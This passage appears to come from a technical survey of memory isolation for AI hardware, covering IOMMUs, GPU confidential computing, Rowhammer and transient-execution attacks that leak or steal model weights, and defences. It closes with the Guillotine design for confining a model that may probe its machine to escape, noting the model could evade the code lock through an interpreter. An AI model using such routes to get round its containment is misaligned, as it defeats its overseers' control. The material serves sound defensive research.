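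### Standards and chips

Arm made Morello for evaluation and lent or gave it to companies and universities. Cambridge's CHERI Research Centre now does its hardware research on RISC-V, where CHERI is not yet an official standard.

RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* describes the six stages that a RISC-V specification passes through. Stabilisation is followed by a freeze, a 30-day public review and final approval. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* set the freeze for 15 June 2025, but the CHERI draft was still marked "Stable" in May 2026, which means that limited changes are likely and anything could still change. The CHERI Research Centre still listed the standard as current work in August 2026.

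CHERI's support for hypervisors is further behind. The draft lists it as experimental because nobody has fully prototyped it. Cloud servers depend on hypervisors, so they will probably have to wait longer for CHERI than phones or small devices.

*CHERIoT* is a version of CHERI for microcontrollers that includes protection against stale pointers. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first chip to use it, SCI Semiconductor's ICENI, which runs at up to 250 MHz. A co-founder of SCI wrote the announcement. By September, SCI had raised £5 million to increase production and had more than £2 million in orders, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026).

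Ordinary Arm servers with MTE offer these checks today, and a tagging scheme for x86 processors, called ChkTag, is in development. Either would protect only code that runs on the CPU, since GPU code needs its own bounds checks.

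## Controlling reads by and from AI accelerators

An AI accelerator such as a GPU has its own memory and page tables and reads the host's memory by DMA, so the CPU's MMU, region lists and pointer checks do not cover it. A server needs other hardware to limit what the accelerator can read from the host, and additional hardware to limit what the host can read from the accelerator.

### One read through an IOMMU

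An IOMMU checks the accelerator's reads of host memory. According to RISC-V, it uses the same page table formats as the CPU's MMU. Each device can have its own tables, so the IOMMU must first identify the device that sent the request. On PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, every request carries a 16-bit number that identifies its sender. Eight bits give the bus, five give the device on that bus, and three give the function within the device.

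Suppose a GPU is device 0 on bus 7 and uses function 0, which makes its number 0x0700. Its driver wants it to read some text from physical page 0x80123. Before the transfer, the driver asks the kernel to map that page for the GPU. The kernel adds an entry to the GPU's table that places the page at device address 0x10000 and permits only reading. The GPU then requests four bytes at 0x10008:

1. The IOMMU uses 0x0700 to find the GPU's *device context*, a record in main memory that gives the location of the GPU's page table.
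2. It looks up page 0x10 in that table and finds physical page 0x80123, with permission to read.
3. It adds the offset 8 and sends 0x80123008 to the memory, which returns the four bytes.

Other requests might go differently:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| The GPU reads 0x11008 | Fault, because the GPU's table has no entry for that page |
| The GPU writes to 0x10008 | Fault, because the entry permits only reading |
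| A network card reads 0x10008 | The IOMMU uses the network card's table, which has no entry for the text |

The kernel can log these faults. The sample messages in Linux's guide *x86 IOMMU Support* give the device's number, the address and the reason for the fault, such as a missing write permission.

One page table for the whole GPU would let all the programs on it read the same host memory. A request can therefore also carry a process number of up to 20 bits, which the IOMMU uses to choose a separate table for each program. RISC-V's *Data Structures* gives a GPU as an example. With this arrangement, the GPU can use the same virtual addresses as the program running on the CPU.

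After the transfer, the driver removes the mapping. The IOMMU caches recent translations, so the kernel also has to clear the old one. In lazy mode, Linux postpones this step to save time, and the GPU may still be able to read the page for a short while after the driver has taken it back. The GPU can also read anything else on the same page.

### When the IOMMU is off or bypassed

Software can switch off an IOMMU's translation and protection for a device. In this setting, which RISC-V calls *Bare*, the addresses that the device sends are physical addresses. A faulty or malicious GPU could then read the kernel's memory, other programs' encryption keys and the memory of every virtual machine on the server. It could also write to that memory and so change the CPU's page tables. A bug in the GPU's driver alone might cause such reads and writes, because the driver tells the GPU which addresses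 to use.

Administrators sometimes choose such a setting to fix a problem. For example, the Linux guide suggests two options for integrated graphics that do not work properly. One turns off the IOMMU for Intel's graphics, and the other makes AMD's IOMMU map every address to itself. The guide asks people to report a bug if either option helps, so its developers probably see both as temporary fixes.

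A device can also bypass the check while the IOMMU is on. PCIe has an optional service that lets a device store translations itself and mark later requests as already translated. These requests usually contain physical addresses, which the IOMMU does not translate again, so a malicious device could put any address in them. A hypervisor can prevent this by giving the device guest physical addresses, which the IOMMU must still translate through the second-stage table. It can also require the device to prove which firmware it is running before turning the service on.

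Requests between two devices are another exception. According to the Linux guide, Intel's IOMMU does not translate them, so it would not stop a network card from reading a GPU's memory directly. RISC-V requires hypervisors that hand out guest physical addresses to configure PCIe to route these requests through the host, where the IOMMU can check them.

### How GPUs keep programs apart

Another MMU, inside the GPU, translates the addresses that GPU programs use. The driver normally gives each program its own page tables, so a pointer in one program does not lead to another program's data. This protection depends on the driver and on the tables staying intact, so an attacker who can flip bits in the tables' memory may be able to break it. Nvidia also lets administrators divide some GPUs into partitions, each with its own share of the memory. Partitions isolate users more strongly, but their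 fixed sizes can leave memory unused.

Page tables give very coarse protection within a single program. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, tested this on an Nvidia GPU with two arrays of 64 bytes, the second starting 512 bytes after the first. They then wrote past the end of the first array:

| Distance from the start of the first array | Result |
|---|---|
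| 64 bytes | No effect, because the write fell in the gap between the arrays |
| 512 bytes | The write changed the second array |
| 2 megabytes | The GPU stopped the program |

Tests indicated that the GPU probably checks permissions only for blocks of 2 megabytes, which is also the size of its pages. The tests used writes, but a page table should allow stray reads over the same distance. In AI services, one GPU program often handles requests from many users at once, so a bug like Heartbleed in that program could put one user's data in another user's reply.

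### GPUShield

*GPUShield* checks the bounds of each buffer. It does not use wide pointers like CHERI's because a GPU keeps the registers of thousands of threads on the chip at once, up to 256 kilobytes per core in a recent Nvidia design, and wider registers would take up too much space. It helps that GPU programs use few buffers. Across 145 test programs, the average was 6.5 and the maximum was 34.

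GPUShield stores each buffer's bounds in a small table. When a GPU program starts, the driver gives each buffer a random 14-bit number and writes the buffer's address, size and read-only setting into the table under that number. It then encrypts the number with a key that changes each time a program starts, and puts the result in the unused upper bits of the buffer's pointer. An attacker who alters those bits without knowing the key will most likely point to an empty table entry, which causes a fault.

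GPU threads run in groups that execute the same instruction together, so the hardware can check a whole group at once. Suppose a group of 32 threads tries to read 128 consecutive bytes, four per thread, from the start of a 64-byte buffer at 0x2512547000. The lowest address is 0x2512547000 and the highest is 0x251254707F, but the buffer ends at 0x251254703F, so the check fails. If only the first 16 threads were active, the highest address would be 0x251254703F and the read would succeed.

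If the GPU can stop at the exact instruction that made an out-of-bounds access, it raises a fault. Otherwise, it returns zeros for the read or ignores the write, and records the error. The compiler looks for accesses that can never go out of bounds, and the hardware skips the check for those.

In simulations, GPUShield slowed a standard set of programs by 0.8% on average. Nvidia's debugging tool, which does its checks in software, made the same programs about 72 times slower. When two programs shared a GPU, the average slowdown from GPUShield was below 0.3%, although one pair lost 6.2%.

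GPUShield has two main gaps. It treats all the memory that GPU threads allocate at runtime as one buffer, so a thread can read past its own part. It also doesn't restrict the driver, because the driver writes the table. Nobody has built GPUShield into a commercial chip, and its speed on real hardware could differ from the simulation.

Later designs cover more errors but seem to have higher overhead. In *GPUArmor*, Ibn Ziad, Damani and Stephenson (2025) added protection against the use of freed memory and reported an average slowdown of 2.3%. A later version of the paper reports 8%. Both versions need new hardware. *CuSafe* (2026) describes a software tool that works on existing Nvidia GPUs. It slowed 44 programs, including two Llama language models, by an average of 13% and used only 0.3% more memory. That is far better than the older debugging tool, though 13% is still a lot for a company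 that runs thousands of GPUs.

### Blocking the host on Nvidia's H100

An IOMMU checks only the requests that devices send, so it doesn't stop the host from reading the GPU. Host software normally operates a GPU through ranges of physical addresses. Some ranges map to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, and others map to its memory. An administrator of an ordinary server can read and change both, including any model weights in the GPU's memory.

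Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that blocks most of this access. Nvidia has published few details, so researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed how it works (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). They monitored the communication between Nvidia's software and the GPU, and compared their findings with Nvidia's patents and open-source drivers.

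The GPU's confidential computing mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, such as one protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The GPU sets aside a *compute protected region* in its memory for the model and its data. Data there is unencrypted because the GPU has to compute with it, and a filter on the PCIe connection stops the host from reading it.

The GPU also restricts its own programs. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, it cannot access memory outside that region, and any attempt causes a fault. Other engines move data across the boundary. Some of them, called *copy engines*, encrypt whatever leaves the region and decrypt and check whatever enters it. To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a *staging buffer*, which the host can read. A copy engine then fetches the encrypted bytes and decrypts them into the protected region.

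Each transfer also uses a new counter value, so the host cannot replay old data. The GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before that memory becomes visible to the host again.

### What the register filter leaves exposed

Gu and colleagues measured the filter on the control registers with a program that tried to read all 16 megabytes of their address range, four bytes at a time. That took about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

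| What the read returned | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of reads that returned a nonzero value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. This is a better measure of how much the filter hid than the 99.78% figure, because most of the addresses in that figure had returned errors before, so there may have been nothing to hide. Blocked reads return zeros, as they do with Arm's TZC-380.

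Some registers have to stay readable so that the host can manage the GPU. Nvidia does not publish what most of them do, and Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the 1,042 exposed values are harmless. They want Nvidia to explain what each one is for.

### Findings reported to Nvidia

Since the host cannot read the protected region, the researchers examined the traffic that passes through memory it can read. They reported these problems to Nvidia's security team:

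| Traffic | What the host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | The contents are encrypted, but the headers and queue positions are not. The host could track commands, and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop them |
| Memory transfers by that processor | Large transfers take longer, which could reveal their size |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | The host can tell when a new fault occurs |
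| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | One command queue is unprotected, although signatures may stop the GPU from running altered commands |
| Erasing memory after use | The host can read the erase commands and tamper with the signal that reports completion |

These findings did not expose a model's weights or a user's prompt, but they show that access checks and encryption can protect data without hiding when and how a program uses it.

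Programs send weights and prompts to the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. This is the most important path for AI, but it is the one Gu and colleagues know least about, because CUDA's main components are closed-source. They could see CUDA collecting the right encryption keys but had to infer the rest. They tested only one GPU at a time because their server did not support confidential mode across several.

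The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's, because the confidential virtual machine holds the keys and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore get the GPU's data too. BadRAM made such a break-in possible before AMD's fix.

### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so a model can run in confidential mode across several of them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on a server with eight B200s. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and the same GPUs:

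| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with poorly configured software | 30–40% |

The authors work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, but they also published the high figures and the settings that produced them. They assumed the system was secure and tested only its speed.

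The slowdown comes from encrypted communication rather than from the access check. Long calculations inside the GPU were practically as fast as before, even though they constantly read protected memory. But each command the CPU sent to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because it went through an encrypted channel.

A delay of 12 microseconds per command adds up because a language model can need many commands for every step of its output. In one test with the inference program vLLM, each step took about 185 commands, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, so the per-command delay accounts for nearly all of it. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of operations and submitting it as a single command. In a simplified test, that reduced the time per step from 2.41 times the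 normal value to 1.04 times.

In another test, GPU idle time caused the losses of 34–39%. Inference software normally copies each new piece of output to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the unpatched program had to finish each copy before the GPU could start on the next piece. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker eliminated almost all of the loss.

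Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slowed typical group transfers by about 10%, and small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. Training exchanges a lot of data between GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid attribute its entire 10–13% slowdown to this encryption. It slows inference most when the answers are short. With eight GPUs and a fixed prompt length, the slowdown was 14% for answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

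Loading a model also takes much longer, because the weights have to cross the encrypted PCIe connection. Transfers to a GPU ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. If eight GPUs shared the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model, each would take about 29 seconds to load its share instead of two. The delay hardly matters for a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it would matter for one that switches models every few minutes.

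Confidential mode also turns off detailed timing and profiling on the GPU, since they could leak protected data. Developers therefore lose some of the tools they normally use to find out why a model runs slowly.

### Ascend-CC: the accelerator refuses the host

Nvidia's design requires trusting a virtual machine on the host's CPU. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) describe a design that doesn't require trusting any part of the host. The researchers, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator and needed no new hardware. They aimed to protect a model's owner and its users from the cloud provider and from each other.

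The Ascend chip has its own IOMMU, which checks every PCIe transfer into or out of its memory. In Ascend-CC, only a control processor on the chip can change that IOMMU's tables. A model runs as follows:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the accelerator. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs that use them, and the user encrypts the prompt.
2. The host copies the encrypted data to the accelerator and tells it to run the model.
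3. The accelerator removes the host's mappings for the model, the prompt and the working memory. If this fails, it stops.
4. It checks the list of tasks that the host has submitted.
5. It decrypts the model and the prompt, and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the answer with the user's key, and only then maps the answer's memory again so that the host can collect it.

The accelerator removes the mappings and waits for confirmation that they are gone before it decrypts the weights. Otherwise, the host could read the decrypted weights before the mappings were removed. The accelerator also overwrites the prompt with zeros before it lets the host use that memory again.

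Step 4 is meant to prevent an attack that the IOMMU cannot stop. The host decides which tasks the accelerator runs, so it could add one that copies some of the weights into the answer, which a user working with the host could then decrypt. The IOMMU cannot stop this because the accelerator would do the copying inside its own memory. The owner therefore supplies a cryptographic code calculated from the model's programs in their correct order, and the user supplies one calculated from the addresses where the host has put them. The accelerator recalculates both codes and stops if either does not match.

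Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 draft asks for accelerators that can refuse the host by themselves, call this approach promising.

### Ascend-CC's speed and its limits

Ascend-CC slowed Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1% in most tests. A model with 125 million parameters slowed by 16% when the prompt was 50 tokens long, but by 0.9% when it was about 2,000. Encryption takes a roughly fixed time, so it makes up a smaller share of the total when the model has more calculating to do. Loading the small model took 50–71% longer because the accelerator has to decrypt the weights before using them.

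These figures look better than Blackwell's, but the two sets of tests are hard to compare. Dhar and colleagues used one accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is too small for a model with 70 billion parameters. They also did not have to encrypt traffic between accelerators, which is the main remaining source of overhead on Blackwell once the software is well configured. Their design serves only one customer per accelerator at a time, though the researchers argue that this matters little because large language models fill the memory anyway.

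The security analysis is informal and leaves out denial of service and side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing. It also assumes that the accelerator is trustworthy. That is a fairly big assumption, because the control processor runs a small version of Linux, and a bug there could let an attacker restore the host's mappings while the weights are decrypted.

The chip accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed, and it reports which version it is running, so a model's owner can refuse to send weights to a chip with old or altered firmware. But if Huawei signed a version that left the host's mappings in place, the chip would run it, and the owner would have to learn from another source that the version was unsafe.

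## How protected data can be read despite the checks

Page tables, region lists and pointer bounds protect data only if the hardware behaves as its manual describes. A refused read must leave no trace of the data, the memory holding the access rules must keep them unchanged, and the circuit applying them must work every time. Researchers have made each of these conditions fail, on real chips or in emulators, often when the rules themselves were correct.

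### Meltdown: a check that came too late

A load from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor starts on later instructions and discards their results if it should not have run them. This is called *transient execution*. Discarding the results restores the registers but not the caches, which may still hold data that the discarded instructions fetched. A program can detect this because cached locations are faster to read.

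*Meltdown*, which Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues published in January 2018, used this effect to read kernel memory on most Intel processors of the time. Operating systems still kept the kernel's pages in every program's page table, marked as kernel-only. When a program read one of these pages, the processor checked the permission and raised a fault. But it had already fetched the data, and the next instructions could briefly compute with the forbidden byte. If one of them used the byte to choose which of 256 locations to read, that location ended up in the cache. The program could then time a read from each location and work out the byte from which one was fastest.

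The researchers read up to 503 kilobytes per second this way. Linux kernels mapped nearly all physical memory into their own address range, so a program could read other programs' passwords and keys as well as the kernel's data.

Operating systems responded with *kernel page-table isolation*, which gives each program two page tables. The MMU uses the full table while the kernel runs, and one that omits almost all of the kernel's pages while the program runs. With the second table in use, the processor has no physical address for the secret, so it cannot fetch the data even before the permission check finishes.

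The processor now has to switch tables whenever a program calls the kernel and again when the kernel returns. Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer who worked on the Linux version, put the typical slowdown at about 5%. The worst he had seen was about 30%, in a networking test that called the kernel very often. Newer processors block Meltdown in hardware and don't need the second table for this purpose.

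### Spectre: permitted reads that leak

Spectre, which researchers disclosed at the same time, makes a victim program leak data that the program is allowed to read. Suppose a server reads entry *i* of a table only if *i* is less than the table's length. The processor predicts the result of that comparison from earlier ones. After many valid requests, it predicts that the next will be valid too, so if *i* is too large, it may read past the end of the table before the comparison finishes. If later instructions use the data it read to choose another location to read, the cache again reveals the data.

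The MMU allows the read because all the pages belong to the server. Kernel page-table isolation doesn't prevent it either. The check that failed is in the server's own code, and the processor executed the instructions after it before the check had finished. Programmers can add barrier instructions that make the processor wait, but they have to find the vulnerable places first, and using barriers everywhere would make programs very slow.

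In another version of Spectre, the attacker influences the processor's prediction of where a jump in the victim's code will lead. The victim then briefly runs code that the attacker has chosen from the victim's own memory. Processor makers responded by labelling predictions with the privilege mode they came from and adding instructions that clear the predictor.

Two attacks from ETH Zurich in 2025 got around these defences. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi found that Intel's predictor updates its records after a short delay. If the processor switches from a program to the kernel during that delay, it can store the program's prediction under the kernel's label. *VMScape* targeted the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program on the host. The processor did not fully separate that program's predictions from the guest's, so the guest could make the program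 leak its memory.

| Attack | Affected processors | Highest reported read rate | Cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown (2018) | Most Intel processors of the time | 503 kilobytes per second | About 5%, up to about 30% |
| Branch Privilege Injection (May 2025) | Intel from the ninth Core generation | 5.6 kilobytes per second | Up to 2.7% |
| VMScape (September 2025) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5, Intel Coffee Lake | 32 bytes per second | About 1% in common workloads |

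These rates are a bigger obstacle to stealing large secrets than small ones. At 5.6 kilobytes per second, copying the 810 gigabytes of weights in the largest Llama 3.1 model would take about four and a half years. At VMScape's 32 bytes per second, an attacker who has found a typical encryption key can read it in one second. If the weights are stored encrypted on a disk, an attacker would do much better to steal the key.

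### How a flipped bit changes a page table

Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Each time the memory opens a row to read it, cells in neighbouring rows can lose a little charge. The memory restores the charge in every row at regular intervals, but an attacker who opens the same rows often enough can flip a neighbouring bit before it is restored. This attack, called *Rowhammer*, has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells more closely. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that flipping a bit required opening a row about 139,000 times in DDR3 memory, but as few as 4,800 times in LPDDR4, a newer type for mobile devices.

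In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker's program repeatedly reads its own memory, which the access checks allow. These reads can flip bits in a neighbouring row of memory. If that row holds a page table, a flipped bit can change which physical memory the program can read.

The RISC-V page-table entry 0x20048C53, for example, lets a program read physical page 0x80123. If bit 12 of the entry flips from 0 to 1, the entry becomes 0x20049C53, which points to page 0x80127. The MMU uses the new entry just as it used the old one, so the program can now read page 0x80127, even if that page belongs to other software. The damage is much worse if the entry also permits writing and the new page contains one of the program's own page tables, because the program can then write any entry into that table and reach any page.

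### Three attacks on GPUs

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. They produced only eight bit flips in four *banks* (sections of a memory chip) of an Nvidia RTX A6000. One flipped bit was enough to cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

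At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, three teams went further and changed the GPU's page tables. All three attacks start from an ordinary GPU program without special rights:

| Attack | GPUs | Bit flips | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 25 tested, takeover shown on the RTX A6000 | 129 per bank on average | Reads and writes all memory if the IOMMU is off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 in total | Reads and writes all memory if the IOMMU is off |
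| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | About 6 per bank | Takes over the kernel even if the IOMMU is on |

Nvidia's driver normally keeps page tables in a separate area from users' data, but when that area is full, it puts new page tables in memory from the same pool as the data. The attackers used this to get a page table next to rows they could hammer.

Hu and colleagues could exploit only 16 of the 128 bits in a GPU page-table entry, or 12.5%. The rows they hammered also had to be in a different two-megabyte block from the page table, which they estimated would happen at least 37.5% of the time. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 4.7% of flips would be usable, but in practice 9.2% were. This was enough for the attack because the card had tens of thousands of flips. Once they had found a suitable bit, the attack took 63.2 seconds on average over 100 trials.

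*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, shows that a single flipped bit can change the page directory, a higher-level table, so that it points to a fake page table.

A two-bit field in each entry of the GPU's page table determines whether an address refers to the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who controls the table can therefore make the GPU send DMA requests for any page on the host. An IOMMU would block most of these requests, but Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that it is off in default BIOS settings, which Tom's Hardware attributes to compatibility problems. Turning it on stops GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host this way. It does not protect other users' data on the GPU, because the IOMMU doesn't check the GPU's reads of its own memory.

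### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the host while the IOMMU was working as intended. The GPU reports to its driver through buffers in host memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. The driver, which runs in the kernel, used data from those buffers without checking it properly.

In one case, a message specified how many blocks of data the driver should copy into a kernel buffer. The buffer had room for 16, but the driver accepted larger numbers. A compromised GPU could therefore make the driver write past the end of the buffer and overwrite pointers stored there. This let the researchers change kernel memory and give their program administrator rights. The bug is much like Heartbleed, except that Heartbleed read too much data instead of writing too much.

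Researchers found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without enough checking, and the attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. Developers can fix such bugs in software by treating everything the GPU sends as untrusted. That would block this route to the host, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory.

That control is a serious threat to AI services. Lin and colleagues read secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library and weights from a language model. They also changed one branch instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models using the library from as much as 80% to zero.

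The GPUBreach team told Nvidia about the attack in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The team also told Google, which paid a $600 reward. Nvidia's main advice at the time was to turn on error-correcting memory, as it had recommended after GPUHammer.

### What error-correcting memory can stop

*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair errors. On Nvidia's workstation cards, researchers believe one extra byte protects each 16 bytes of data. This code corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three can look like a single error and cause the hardware to change the wrong bit. ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%, so many owners leave it off. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that rented out affected cards with ECC off by default.

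ECC was a good defence while attacks caused only a few bit flips. An attack needs at least two flips in the same 16 bytes to defeat it, and eight random flips in four banks have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a pair. But the expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many pairs.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) timed their accesses around the memory's built-in Rowhammer defence and concentrated them on the rows next to the target. With ECC off, this caused about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. The RTX A5000 was the most vulnerable. Its four tested banks had about 94,000 flips, which would produce around 265 pairs if they fell at random, and the researchers found 306. Across all four cards, they found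 387 double flips and two triple flips.

They then turned ECC on for the A6000 and still took over the host. They did it in two ways:

| Error in the page table | Why the attack worked | IOMMU setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three flipped bits | ECC altered a fourth bit and reported a successful repair, so the attacker's program kept running | Worked with it on, using GPUBreach's driver bugs |
| Two flipped bits | ECC detected the error, but GPU programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds, and the attack needed less than one | Worked only with it off |

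Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. Their other cards were in a cloud that did not let them turn ECC on.

Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026 and, according to The Next Web, now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors, and restricting untrusted programs. This advice is sensible, but the triple-flip attack shows that the two settings are not enough by themselves. Monitoring is also limited, because the counter for corrected errors largely stopped counting after a few thousand in the GPUThor tests. An administrator who checks it only occasionally could therefore underestimate an attack.

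The accelerators that run the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the GPUThor researchers caused no flips in the HBM cards they tested, nor in cards with GDDR6X or newer cards with GDDR6. However, Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2, and many server GPUs use an error-correcting code (ECC) of the same strength as the A6000's. If somebody finds a pattern that causes enough flips in HBM, ECC will probably not stop the attack there either.

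### Faults in CHERI's checks

If a fault changes a CHERI pointer's bounds or validity tag, the hardware may allow an access that it should block. CHERI's guarantees don't cover this, because its designers explicitly exclude physical attacks.

Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a master's thesis carried out at Ericsson, tested what such faults could do. Attackers can cause them with laser light, electromagnetic pulses or sudden changes in a chip's supply voltage. Rowhammer may also let them do it from software. Schreyer simulated the effects in an emulator of a RISC-V processor with CHERI:

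| Simulated fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| A flipped tag | An invalid pointer becomes valid |
| A flipped bit in the compressed bounds | The pointer covers a larger or shifted area |
| A skipped check | A store goes ahead without any test of its pointer |

In one test, a pointer covered 511 bytes. Flipping one bit of its compressed bounds moved the lower end down by 2,048 bytes, which extended its range to 2,559 bytes. In another test, CHERI removed the tag from a pointer that one process passed to another. Flipping the tag made the pointer usable again.

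Schreyer also attacked the protection against stale pointers. CheriBSD searches for these pointers using a table of bits that marks freed memory. Clearing the right bit made the search miss a stale pointer, which still worked after the system had reused the memory.

Schreyer used these faults to carry out four kinds of attack, each needing only one or two faults: overflowing a buffer, redirecting the program, changing data that controlled a decision, and using freed memory. The skipped checks applied only to writes, so the thesis does not show that skipping a check would let a program read a secret. However, a pointer with wider bounds should allow extra reads if it has read permission.

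Real attackers would find it hard to succeed with only one or two faults. The emulator changed exactly the right bit at the right moment, whereas a laser or voltage pulse may miss many times and crash the machine. The attacker also knew the program's layout and an existing bug in it, and the emulated memory had no error-correcting code (ECC). On an ordinary processor, an attacker might be able to exploit the same bug without any fault, so CHERI still makes the attack considerably harder.

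Schreyer recommends using ECC for the memory that holds CHERI pointers, adding authentication codes for the pointers' fields, and repeating important checks. The system could also verify the table of freed memory before using it.

### Comparing the remedies

These defences fall into a few groups, and each one leaves some of the attacks possible:

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
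| Physical separation | Leaks through shared caches and predictors, and flips in neighbouring rows | Errors in software that passes data between the separated parts |
| Clearing shared state | Leaks to or from whatever runs next on the same core | Programs that run at the same time, Rowhammer and physical faults |
| Encryption with integrity protection | Changed page tables and other altered data in memory | Leaks inside the processor, which works with decrypted data |
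| Redundancy, such as ECC or repeated checks | Accidental errors and a few deliberate ones | Attackers who can cause more errors than the design allows for |

Guillotine relies on physical separation because it covers the most kinds of attack. Physical separation is also the most expensive defense, because a cloud provider that gives each customer a separate GPU cannot sell the idle time to anyone else. A cheaper form of separation would help against the GPU attacks. If Nvidia's driver always kept page tables well away from users' data, an attacker would find it very hard to hammer them. The driver would have to use the rows' physical positions, which do not follow the order of their addresses.

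Clearing shared state slows the processor little if it happens rarely. The fix for VMScape, for example, clears the branch predictor only when control passes from a guest to the hypervisor's user-space program. Clearing cannot help while two programs run on the same core at the same time, and designers have to know what to clear. Branch Privilege Injection worked because some predictor updates were still in progress when the processor changed privilege modes.

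For page tables, integrity protection seems more promising than stronger ECC. The hardware would store a short cryptographic code with each entry and refuse any entry that did not match its code, however many bits had flipped. The GPUBreach researchers expect this to stop their attack completely, although an attacker could still crash the GPU. The code would also have to detect old entries, since aliasing attacks can restore data that was once valid. Encrypting memory does not protect data inside the processor. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used transient execution to take keys from Intel's original SGX, which both encrypts its memory and detects changes to it.

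Redundancy is the easiest remedy to add to existing designs. Owners of affected Nvidia cards should probably turn ECC on despite GPUThor, since ECC blocks the weaker attacks and makes the stronger one take days. Performing a CHERI check twice would force an attacker to disturb both checks. None of these remedies would have corrected the bug in Nvidia's driver, which lacked an ordinary comparison of message size with buffer size.

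## Using memory isolation to confine AI models and agents

Guillotine gives an AI model its own processor cores, partly to prevent attacks through shared caches and predictors. Mickens and colleagues assume that the model may study the machine it runs on to find a way out.

### What a model can reach in Guillotine

A model core has no bus to the hypervisor's memory, and it can use disks, networks and GPUs only by asking a hypervisor core. Suppose the model needs a file from a disk. The hypervisor has given it a *port* for that disk, which is an address in the shared region. The exchange has four steps:

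1. The model core writes the details of its request at an agreed place in the shared region, then writes to the port's address.
2. That write interrupts a hypervisor core, which reads the request and checks whether it is reasonable.
3. If it is, the hypervisor core reads the file from the disk and copies it into the shared region.
4. The hypervisor core interrupts the model core, which collects the file.

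The hardware limits how many interrupts a hypervisor core receives, so the model cannot freeze it with a flood of requests.

The missing bus is also why Mickens and colleagues drop second-stage page tables. The model can even run its own operating system and write its own page tables, because any physical address it puts in them refers to its own memory, the shared region or nothing. This separation makes the design less flexible, since idle cores and memory on one side cannot be used for work on the other.

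A hypervisor core can lock the model core's MMU to stop the model from rewriting its code. The hardware then records where executable memory starts and ends, and rejects any page-table entry that would make pages outside that range executable or let the model read or change pages inside it.

The model can get around this lock if its code includes an interpreter for a language such as Python. It can write a new program as ordinary data and have the interpreter run it, without any new executable pages. Mickens and colleagues also want to prevent the model from accessing pages that contain weights, but the lock they describe covers only executable pages, and whatever computes the model's output has to read the weights.

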